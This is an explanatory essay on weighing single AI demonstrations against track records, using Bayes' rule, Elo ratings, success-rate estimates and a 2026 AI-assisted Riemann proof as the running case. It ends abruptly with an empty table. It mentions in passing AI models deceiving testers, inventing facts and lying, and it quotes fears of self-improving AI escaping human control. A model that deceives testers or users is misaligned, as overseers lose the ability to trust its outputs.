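# How much one striking demonstration should change beliefs about an AI model

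## Demonstrations, track records and the arithmetic of updating

People's beliefs about an AI model rest partly on its track record, meaning the accumulated results on the model or its predecessors, such as test scores, problems already solved and months of ordinary use. They also rest on demonstrations, which are single publicised instances of a model doing something notable, good or bad, such as solving a famous problem or deceiving a tester. One demonstration often changes opinion more in a day than months of test results do. How much it should change opinion is a question about evidence, and statisticians and the designers of chess ratings have answered closely related questions.

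### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked with an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, as Forshaw reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

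The proof was confirmed correct within a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written proof checkers accepted the argument. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves matches the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics.

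People who accepted all this drew opposite conclusions from it. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) took the proof as a sign that AI systems may within months be good enough at AI research to start improving themselves, and that humans might not be able to control the result. He reasoned that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet weapons-grade but was made by a process that may be able to enrich it further. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his statement.

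Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for AI, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and then argued that it changes little. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus points out that an exceptional mathematician steered the work for months. The work also leaned on Lean and on Mathlib, over two million lines of mathematics that people had formalised over many years, and medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus's comparison is with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little outside chess. (One of his complaints, that a 250,000-page proof is hardly elegant, rested on a figure that Alpöge withdrew as a joke the next day. The true length is about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann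 Hypothesis*.)

Some of the disagreement comes from what people expected beforehand. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recounts the six months before the announcement. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a moderately famous conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems that carry a million-dollar prize, and in October it released some seven hundred results at once. One of these confined the zeros of the zeta function to a band around the line where Riemann conjectured they lie. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thought this partial result already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have. The night before the announcement,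 a dinner companion asked him whether a proof was still several years off, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

Most forecasters were far more sceptical. The central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, though Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters there do not keep their forecasts up to date. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Someone who held Aaronson's view on 19 November had less to revise on the 20th than someone who held the Metaculus view, although both could see the same track record.

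### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The Riemann proof is evidence about a capability, meaning what a model can do when it is well prompted and equipped. A propensity is how often a model does something under given conditions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes the difference as what a system can do versus what it tends to do. A model can be capable of doing a task well without tending to do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but biased by age or gender, so it produces poor allocations that it had the ability to avoid.

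More of a capability does not hurt on a task that calls for it, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15, but a reckless system picks the chance of $500 and an over-cautious one picks the certain $10. The team predicted models' performance on tasks better from measurements of both capability and propensity than from either alone. Regulation has begun to reflect the difference. According to a summary by the Georgetown research centre CSET, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies looking for serious risks to examine a model's propensities, such as a tendency to invent facts, as well as its capabilities.

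The proof shows that Claude could do this with Alpöge, Lean, Mathlib and months of work. It is much weaker evidence of Claude's success rate (the share of attempts at a defined task that succeed), and almost no evidence of how the model behaves when no one is steering it. With misbehaviour, by contrast, the open question is usually how often it happens, since few people doubt that a model can lie to a user.

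### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard account of how evidence should change a belief is Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes. It is easiest to use with odds in place of percentages. A belief of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, one chance for and four against. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

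The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can do a certain kind of programming work, and gives it one test task. A capable model would succeed half the time, and an incapable one would succeed by luck one time in eight. The model succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 1/2 divided by 1/8, which is 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives 4 to 4, so the evaluator's belief rises from 20% to 50%.

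Counting gives the same answer. Suppose that twenty of a hundred models like this one are capable. Ten of those twenty succeed, and so do ten of the eighty incapable models, so half of the twenty successes come from capable models.

A failure is also evidence. Capable models fail half the time and incapable ones seven times in eight, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is 4/7, and the evaluator's probability that the model is capable drops from 20% to 12.5%. The table gives the results of the same test for evaluators who started with different beliefs.

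| Belief before the test | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 36% |
| 80% | 94% | 70% |

The same success raises one evaluator's estimate by thirty percentage points and another's by less than six. Neither is making a mistake, because they started with different estimates, and one result is not enough to make them agree.

The evaluator who starts at 20% should also expect a success only 20% of the time. A success would raise the belief to 50% and a failure would lower it to 12.5%, so the average, weighted by the probability of each result, is still 20%. It is therefore a mistake to plan to raise the belief after a success but leave it unchanged after a failure. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator would have heard about a failure, which is not true when a company tries many times and publishes once.

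A likelihood ratio is specific to a claim, which explains much of the disagreement over the Riemann proof. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) concluded that AI has overtaken people in what is arguably their hardest mental work. For a claim about mathematics, the ratio is plainly large, since a system weak at mathematics would almost never have contributed what Claude did. For the claim that the same model could drive AI research, Häggström's argument also implies a large ratio, because he thinks the two abilities go together. Marcus's argument implies a ratio near 1. If the proof depended heavily on an expert guide, a checking language and a huge formal library, then a model of no great use elsewhere could have produced it almost as easily. Bayes' rule cannot determine which of them is right, but it does show that they disagree about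 how mathematical skill relates to other skills, so admiring the proof more would not settle their dispute.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how strong the evidence must be to justify a given change of belief. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz reports that the market probability of someone resolving it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week of the Riemann announcement. In odds, that is a move from 1:19 to better than 1:1. To justify it, the week's news would have to be more than 19 times as probable if the problem will be resolved before 2028 as if it won't. That news included both the Riemann proof and a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which Alpöge and a colleague announced the same day. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction but also thought the old 5% was too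 low. If it was, some of the rise came from traders correcting their earlier estimate rather than responding to the news.

### Elo ratings and the Bradley–Terry model

Nobody can look up the two probabilities that go into a likelihood ratio for a new AI model. Chess federations face a similar difficulty with players and have dealt with it for decades by means of a rule that Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised. A rating is a number that estimates a competitor's strength from its results against others. Before each game the Elo system turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score between 0 and 1, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0. Afterwards each rating moves in proportion to how far the result departed from the expectation:

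new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K, the K-factor, turns that departure into rating points. Its size is a matter of choice, and some later systems let the step depend on how uncertain the old rating is. The expected score of player A against player B usually comes from an S-shaped curve called the logistic:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating) / 400))

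Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of one half. If A is rated 400 points above B, the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, so A's expected score is 1/1.1, about 0.91, and B's is about 0.09. Leaving draws aside, A is a 10 to 1 favourite. The odds are 100 to 1 for a gap of 800 points and a little over 3 to 1 for a gap of 200. The 400 in the formula is a convention that sets the size of a rating point.

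With K at 20, the 400-point favourite gains 1.8 points for winning and loses 18.2 for losing. These odds differ from those in Bayes' rule because they concern who wins a game rather than whether a claim is true. But under both methods, a result everyone expected should change little, however brilliant the play.

*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that Elo's rule has an implicit probability model, although the chess and football federations use the rule without stating one. When the expected score follows the logistic curve, each update is a small step towards the ratings that would make the observed results most probable. Because the steps are small, ratings take time to settle. In six years of data on men's national football teams, Szczecinski found that the ratings of the vast majority had still not settled.

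The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each competitor a strength and calculates the probability that one beats another from the difference between their strengths. On the 400-point scale, that probability is Elo's expected score. Elo's rule revises ratings one game at a time, while an analyst fitting a Bradley–Terry model usually uses all the games at once to find the strengths that best explain them.

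Arena leaderboards now rank AI models this way. A visitor to an arena site types a prompt, reads two answers from anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site treats each vote as a game between the two models and calculates ratings from all the votes.

Rating systems are a useful comparison because they must produce a number after every game, so their designers had to decide in advance how much one result counts. Thousands of later games show whether that decision was a good one. Commentators on AI rarely decide in advance how much one demonstration should count.

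The comparison with chess is weaker in other respects, because a demonstration has no fixed opponent with a rating. For ordinary exam questions, test designers can estimate how hard each question is and use that difficulty in place of the opponent's rating. The usual formula, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues set out, is again a logistic curve. But nobody had a difficulty score for the Riemann hypothesis. Just as a rated game raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, the proof could lead people to raise their estimate of the model's ability or lower their estimate of the problem's difficulty. Häggström reports that some people suggested the problem had been easier than expected. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, granted the point and replied that finding much more efficient AI methods might then be easier than expected too.

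Demonstrations also don't follow a schedule. Chess players know their opponents before the results, so the expected score is on record beforehand, whereas people mostly work out what they should have expected from a demonstration after seeing it. The Riemann hypothesis is a partial exception, as Yudkowsky argued. He conceded that one could ask whether the famous problems AI had solved earlier just happened to suit it, but said that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign.

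Naming the problem in advance does not help with unreported failures. A tournament organiser reports every result, including losses. Alpöge and Anthropic had no such duty. If the work on Riemann had failed, there would have been no announcement on 20 November, and the failure would not have been counted against Claude.

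## What one success shows about frequency and about other tasks

A verified success proves that a model can do something, however many failures went unreported. It is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds, and it is evidence about other tasks only to the extent that the abilities involved are correlated. People usually conclude more than this. Someone who hears about the Riemann proof may conclude that Claude now solves hard mathematical problems regularly, or that it must be good at AI research too.

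### What a checked proof settles

The computer checks left very little room for doubt about the mathematics. A false proof could still have passed if the code proved something subtly different from the Riemann hypothesis, assumed the answer somewhere in its 17 million lines, or exploited a bug in the checking program. Two tools had already compared the statement with the standard one in Mathlib. To look for hidden assumptions, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but other people repeated much of the work. According to the Lean community blog, a formal proof shows that two of the checkers would never accept a false argument, as long as set theory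 itself is sound. The checkers also read an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered with them.

None of these checks concerns who found the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' statement congratulates Alpöge and does not mention Claude. The evidence for how the two divided the work is Alpöge's own account, which MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises. He says he started in a simpler mathematical setting and steered the work towards another where two ideas might combine, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The success is still evidence of a capability, but it shows only what Claude can do with guidance from an expert as good as Alpöge.

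Anthropic's next big result seems to have needed less human guidance. On 2 December 2026 the company released a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside rebuild of the code, which three separate proof checkers accepted. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, where the question had been open, rather than the broader class of Banach spaces, for which counterexamples were already known. Anthropic credits the result to an internal Claude research model and says that its researchers read and confirmed the paper and improved the presentation. If that is all they did, the model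 can produce a result of this kind largely by itself.

An unchecked success is weaker evidence than a checked one. On 6 October OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an internal model. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Suppose a capable model would produce a convincing proof half the time, and an incapable one would produce a convincing but wrong proof one time in twenty. The likelihood ratio for an unchecked proof is then 10. A reliable check removes nearly all the wrong proofs, so the ratio for a proof that passes is far larger.

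### From one success to a success rate

Statisticians usually estimate a success rate by treating each attempt as the toss of a coin that lands heads at that unknown rate. They describe a belief about the rate with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. The expected success rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 1 to *b*. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model.

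With no record, a common starting point is the uniform distribution, which treats every success rate as equally likely. This is the beta distribution with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, so the expected rate is 1/2. One success raises *a* to 2 and the expected rate to 2/3.

That estimate is very uncertain. After one success from a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate lies below any value *x* is *x*². Since 0.16² is about 0.025, there is a 2.5% chance that the rate is below about 16%. There is also a 2.5% chance that it is above about 99%, so the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 99%. An evaluator who has seen only one success can rule out only that the model nearly always fails.

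Now suppose the model has succeeded in 12 of 100 attempts. Starting from the same uniform distribution, *a* is 13 and *b* is 89, so the expected rate is 13/102, or 12.7%, and the 95% interval is roughly 7% to 20%. One more success raises the expected rate to 14/103, or 13.6%. That is an increase of less than one percentage point, compared with nearly seventeen for an unknown model.

The change after a success can be written as a single formula:

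new rate = old rate + (1 − old rate) / (*a* + *b* + 1)

This update has the same form as Elo's rule. The actual result is 1, the expected result is the old rate, and the fraction 1/(*a* + *b* + 1) corresponds to the K-factor. That fraction is 1/3 for the unknown model and 1/103 for the model with a hundred earlier attempts.

A uniform start is generous for a hard task, since it gives an untested model an even chance of success. With a lower starting estimate, the effect of one success still depends on the belief behind that estimate. Suppose two evaluators both expect a 5% success rate. The first is fairly sure of that rate and has *a* = 1 and *b* = 19. The second, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1.9, thinks the model almost certainly lacks an essential skill but would succeed fairly often if it had it. After one success, the first evaluator's estimate rises to 9.5% and the second's to 37%. The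 second kind of belief makes sense for tasks where a model either has the necessary skill or doesn't, so a single success on such a task justifies a large change.

These calculations need a defined task and a full list of attempts, so they can't be applied to the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody can measure how often Claude proves it, because it stops being an open problem once somebody has solved it. A success rate would have to cover a wider class, such as famous open problems that people have seriously set Claude to work on, and would have to count the attempts that were quietly abandoned.

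### At least once or every time

Even an exact success rate can make a model look excellent or poor, depending on what the user needs. Evaluators use two measures for this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

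The two measures are equal for a single attempt, but the gap between them grows quickly with more attempts. The table shows both for a model that succeeds 80% of the time.

| Attempts (*k*) | At least one success (pass@k) | Success every time (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 11% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 1.2% |

Pass@k is the relevant measure when failures do little harm and somebody can recognise a success. Formal mathematics fits unusually well, because Lean rejects bad attempts with little effort. A model that finds a proof in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of finding at least one in a hundred attempts. Pass^k matters more for a customer-service agent or a program that edits live databases, because neither has such a filter. Stanford's annual AI Index, as summarised in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one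 in three production attempts*, put the failure rate of AI agents on structured benchmarks at roughly one in three, for models of 2025 and early 2026. At that rate, an agent would complete ten such tasks in a row about 2% of the time, assuming that failures were independent and nobody corrected them.

Independence is a strong assumption. If a model solves half of a set of tasks every time and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%. Its pass@k and pass^k also stay at 50% for any number of attempts, because repeating a task never changes the result. Real models fall somewhere between this case and the coin toss, so an average success rate can't replace either measure.

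Uncertainty about the success rate has a similar effect. The evaluator who started with a uniform distribution and saw one success can average over all the rates that remain possible. The model then has a 98.5% probability of succeeding at least once in its next ten attempts, and a one in six probability of succeeding in all ten. Raising the expected rate of 2/3 to the tenth power gives 1.7% for all ten, which is far too low because it leaves out the chance that the model is very reliable.

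### Why a failure counts for less

In August 2026, three months before Alpöge's announcement, an Anthropic staff member told Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) recounts that the attempt failed, although along the way an unreleased research version of Claude improved a long-standing lower bound on the fraction of the zeta function's zeros that lie where Riemann conjectured they all do. The August and November attempts may have used different versions of Claude and different amounts of human help. Still, an observer in August who concluded from the failure that a proof was out of reach would soon have been wrong.

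A model can fail at a task it is capable of, for example because the prompt is unclear, the model lacks a tool it needs, or the person running it gives up too early. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a capability. Under the test conditions, a capable model would succeed in one attempt out of ten, and an incapable one would never succeed. A checked success would show that the model has the capability. Capable models fail nine times in ten and incapable ones always fail, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and lowers the evaluator's belief from 50% to 47%.

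Repeated failures add up as evidence only if they differ enough from each other. Ten independent failures would lower the same belief to 26%, but ten runs with the same bad prompt are closer to one failure than to ten. An evaluator who wants to show that a model lacks a capability therefore has to vary the prompts, tools and effort, and even then the evidence accumulates slowly.

This asymmetry applies to claims about what a model can do. In estimating how often it succeeds, a failure counts as much as a success. Starting from a uniform prior, one success raises the expected success rate from 1/2 to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3. If a company claims that its model never makes a certain mistake, a single instance of that mistake refutes the claim, while a single success hardly supports it.

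### Carrying a result over to another task

Whether a success in mathematics should raise expectations about anything else depends on the correlation between the two abilities. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities vary together. Call the abilities A and B, and suppose that a demonstration tests only A. If the evaluator's uncertainty about both follows the usual bell curve, the revision for B is:

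change in B = correlation × (spread of B / spread of A) × change in A

This is the ordinary regression formula, where the spread is the standard deviation of the evaluator's uncertainty about each ability before the demonstration. The whole revision carries over to B if the correlation is 1 and the spreads are equal, and none of it does if the correlation is 0.

In this example, a model's mathematical ability and a second ability are both measured on the 400-point chess scale, each with a spread of 100 points. A demonstration raises the estimate of the model's mathematical ability by 200 points, which is a big surprise. The table shows how this changes the estimate of the second ability, and the expected chance of success on a task that requires it, if the evaluator had expected the model to succeed half the time.

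| Correlation | Rise in the other ability | New expected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 160 points | 72% |
| 0.5 | 100 points | 64% |
| 0.2 | 40 points | 56% |

The last column leaves out the remaining uncertainty, and including it would pull each figure slightly towards 50%. This uncertainty is large. With a correlation of 0.5, even perfect knowledge of a model's mathematical ability would reduce the spread for the other ability only from 100 points to 87.

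Researchers can estimate correlations between tasks by running many models on many benchmarks, then use factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that explain the scores. But a correlation across all models is usually too high for judging one demonstration. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so their scores rise together, and an evaluator who knows that a model is new already expects it to score higher. Suppose that scores on two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9, and that each also has a correlation of 0.9 with the model's release date. Among models released at the same time, the correlation between the benchmarks is only 0.47. This lower figure is the right one to use, because a demonstration is surprising relative to what people expected of that particular model.

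In these terms, Häggström and Marcus disagree about the correlation between mathematics and AI research. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. By that argument, the proof is good evidence about tasks where a computer can score the result, such as designing chips or making software faster, and poorer evidence about writing a novel.

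In the Riemann work itself, one nearby skill didn't keep up. Alpöge also tried to produce a version of the argument that people could read. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), the newsletter writer Alberto Romero quotes him calling that version an "unreadable travesty of slop". This fits Yudkowsky's argument reasonably well, because Lean can check a proof but can't test whether a mathematician will understand it.

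### How uneven the abilities are

Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier", a term from Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI. The AI Index gives the example of models that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't reliably tell the time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. In October the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). They completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March.

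Converted to the chess scale, these rates differ by about 420 points between monitoring a training run and writing serving code, and by about 80 between the shorter and longer tasks. From March to October, the agents gained about 180 points on the shorter tasks and 220 on the longer ones. So the gap between two kinds of work inside one company was about twice as large as seven months of progress. Someone who watched an agent monitor a training run perfectly would have learned little about whether it could write serving code.

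The agents did badly at serving code, even though engineers can test whether such code runs and how fast. This result fits Yudkowsky's claim slightly poorly, but a low success rate in October doesn't refute it, because the claim is about what the training methods could achieve in future.

OpenAI's figures are also hard to interpret because the mix of tasks changed between March and October. As The Rundown AI points out, the improvement could come from stronger models, from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, or from both. The rates also cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate. If they kept the tasks they expected agents to fail, the success rate across all research would be lower.

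Even so, direct measurements of AI research are a better guide to AI research than a proof about prime numbers. The Rundown AI reports two more from Anthropic. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The index relies partly on ratings by Claude. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. These gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

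Measurements like these reduce the uncertainty about B. This shrinks the spread of B in the formula, so a success in A can justify only a smaller change. On 20 November, someone who had followed the measurements had less reason to revise their view of AI research than someone who had never seen any. The proof still gave them some reason to revise it, because it came from an unreleased model that public measurements may not have covered.

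Abilities can be uneven even within what looks like a single skill. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 votes from an arena leaderboard, covering 52 models and 116 languages, and fitted separate Bradley–Terry rankings for different language families. Each of the top five models overall was an average of 5 to 14 places away from its overall rank in these separate rankings. Grok-4, one of the five, came last of the 52 in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Some of this difference is probably noise, since small groups of votes can't rank 52 models reliably. But someone who has seen a model write an excellent answer in English should be cautious about assuming that it writes equally well in Arabic.

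### Forecasting in 2026

Forecasting is a useful test of these distinctions because in 2026 it produced both a striking win and a long series of measurements. In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems forecast the same events. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer contest with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588. AI systems held five of the top ten places. The contest ended in September with AI systems in the top two places (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, from the news agency AFP, 2026), the first time an AI had won it.

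De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, because he doubted that they could produce new insights near the limits of human knowledge. By August 2026 they were solving important open problems in mathematics, and he dropped that objection. He was using results in mathematics to judge ability in forecasting, and he had explained why he thought the two were related. He also had direct evidence, since bots were already placing well in forecasting contests.

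Metaculus separately compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals were ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question. The gap was tiny compared with the variation from one question to the next. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. The result is a statistical tie, though it doesn't prove that the teams are equal. On a leaderboard of individuals, people took the top four places and six of the top ten.

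The Cup showed that an AI system can win a forecasting contest against people. It was weaker evidence that AI systems are better forecasters in general, because a winner is the best of a large field on one set of questions. Results also depend heavily on which bots are chosen. A team of all 274 bots in Wilson's comparison trailed the professionals by 12 points per question.

The Cup result was also not very surprising by then. If five of the ten leading entrants are AI systems and all ten are equally good, two AI systems will finish first and second about 22% of the time. The larger change had come earlier, when the bot team went from 20 points per question behind the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 points behind by spring 2026, before any AI had won the Cup.

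## How rating systems set the size of an update

The AI win in the Metaculus Cup told little to anyone who had followed the bots' earlier scores. Chess ratings discount expected results too, because Elo's rule subtracts the expected score from the actual one. The table of expected scores from FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives a player who is more than 735 points ahead a score of 1.00. If a grandmaster rated 2700 beats such an opponent, the difference is zero and the grandmaster's rating stays where it was. A draw would cost half of K, and a loss all of it. (For players below 2650, FIDE counts any gap above 400 points as 400, so they gain a little even from very easy wins.)

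Subtracting the expected score from the actual score also keeps a correct rating from drifting. A player rated 400 points above an opponent loses ten times as many points for a defeat as they gain for a win, but they win ten times as often as they lose, so the gains and losses cancel on average. If a player's rating can be expected to rise, it is already too low.

### Demonstrations that people saw coming

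Beliefs have to balance in the same way. Today's belief must equal the average of the beliefs a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and the evaluator who started at 20% satisfied it. *Divisible Updating*, an economics paper on rules for revising beliefs, describes the property as difficult to explain and harder to motivate.

In a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their current estimate should therefore already be the weighted average, 42%.

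Suppose they underestimate their own reaction and think that a scary-smart GPT-6 would only take them to 20%. Their estimate today is then 18%. Someone offers them $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, but the sale goes through only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. They accept because they expect to value the ticket at $20 in that case. GPT-6 turns out exactly as they had expected, but they now value the ticket at $50, so by their own estimate they have lost $20.

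Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. In an earlier report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. These figures imply that he would put the risk at only about 8% if such systems arrived, but on reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that.

The rule lets people predict the likely direction of a change. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat passenger is 80% sure of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will indicate this. One waterfall in ten would be fatal, so the risk of death is 8%. The passenger should expect to see no sign and the risk to rise to 10%, but there is a 20% chance that the sign appears and the risk falls to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel out.

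A person should therefore never give more than a 50% chance that a belief will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. The same reasoning limits what a single demonstration can do:

belief after the demonstration ≤ belief before it / probability given to the demonstration

Suppose someone is 30% sure that AI will soon do most AI research and thinks a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 80% likely. The proof can raise their belief to at most 37.5%, and only if they would drop to zero without it. The superforecasters who gave a 10% chance to another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year could multiply a belief by up to ten after seeing the proof. That is only an upper limit, and even a very surprising demonstration should leave belief in an unrelated claim unchanged.

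People also rarely predict every detail of a demonstration. Someone who was sure that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, but expected it in 2030, can still learn from the date and from how much Alpöge had to help.

One objection is that the rule assumes people will react sensibly. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows they will overestimate the risk of a crash once on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate in advance to match. For AI, he mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more evidence. Someone who expects a polished demonstration to shock them should either raise their belief now or plan to discount their reaction.

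Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, test whether someone's beliefs have moved too much by comparing how far they move with how much uncertainty they remove. The uncertainty of a belief held with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the belief. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so a belief that starts at 50% will on average show 0.25 of movement by the time the answer is known. A commentator who swings between 40% and 60% with each AI announcement adds 0.04 of movement per swing. After six swings the total is 0.24, yet the commentator is about as unsure as at the start. Contradictory news could cause this once by chance, but someone who does it on question after question is overreacting.

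*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) checks AI agents differently, by comparing each change in belief with the belief held just before. If high beliefs tend to fall, the agent has been overreacting, and if they tend to rise further, it has become entrenched. Noisy measurements distort this check. When a researcher accidentally measures a belief too high, the next measurement will usually be lower, which looks like overreaction.

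### What the K-factor controls

Elo's rule looks like common sense, but it can also be derived from the logistic curve. Write *p* for player A's expected score against player B, and *q* for ln 10 / 400, or about 1/174, which sets how steep the curve is on the 400-point scale. Leaving draws aside, the model gives a win the probability *p* and a loss the probability 1 − *p*. Now raise A's rating by a tiny amount and see how the logarithm of the probability of the actual result changes. After a win it rises at a rate of *q*(1 − *p*) per point. After a loss it falls at a rate of *qp* per point. Both cases fit one expression:

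slope = *q* × (actual score − *p*)

Elo's rule moves the rating in proportion to this slope, with *q* and the step length both absorbed into K. Statisticians call this method stochastic gradient ascent, because it climbs the slope (the gradient) using one game at a time, and each game's result depends partly on luck. Szczecinski shows that Elo's rule matches this method exactly only for the logistic curve. The match is approximate for the bell-curve formula Elo originally used.

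A larger K corrects a wrong rating faster but makes the rating more sensitive to luck. Suppose a player's rating is 100 points too low and the opponents' ratings are correct. Against opponents with the same listed rating, the player's expected score is 0.50, but the actual average is 0.64. With K at 20, the rating rises by about 2.8 points per game, or roughly one thirty-fifth of the gap. It takes about 4/(*q*K) games to close 63% of a gap. Luck also moves the rating in every game, so even a settled rating varies around the player's true strength, with a variance of about K/(2*q*). Doubling K halves the number of games needed to close the gap and doubles this variance.

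FIDE uses three values of K. The table applies Szczecinski's formulas to each.

| K | Players | Games to close 63% of a gap | Typical error of a settled rating |
|---|---|---|---|
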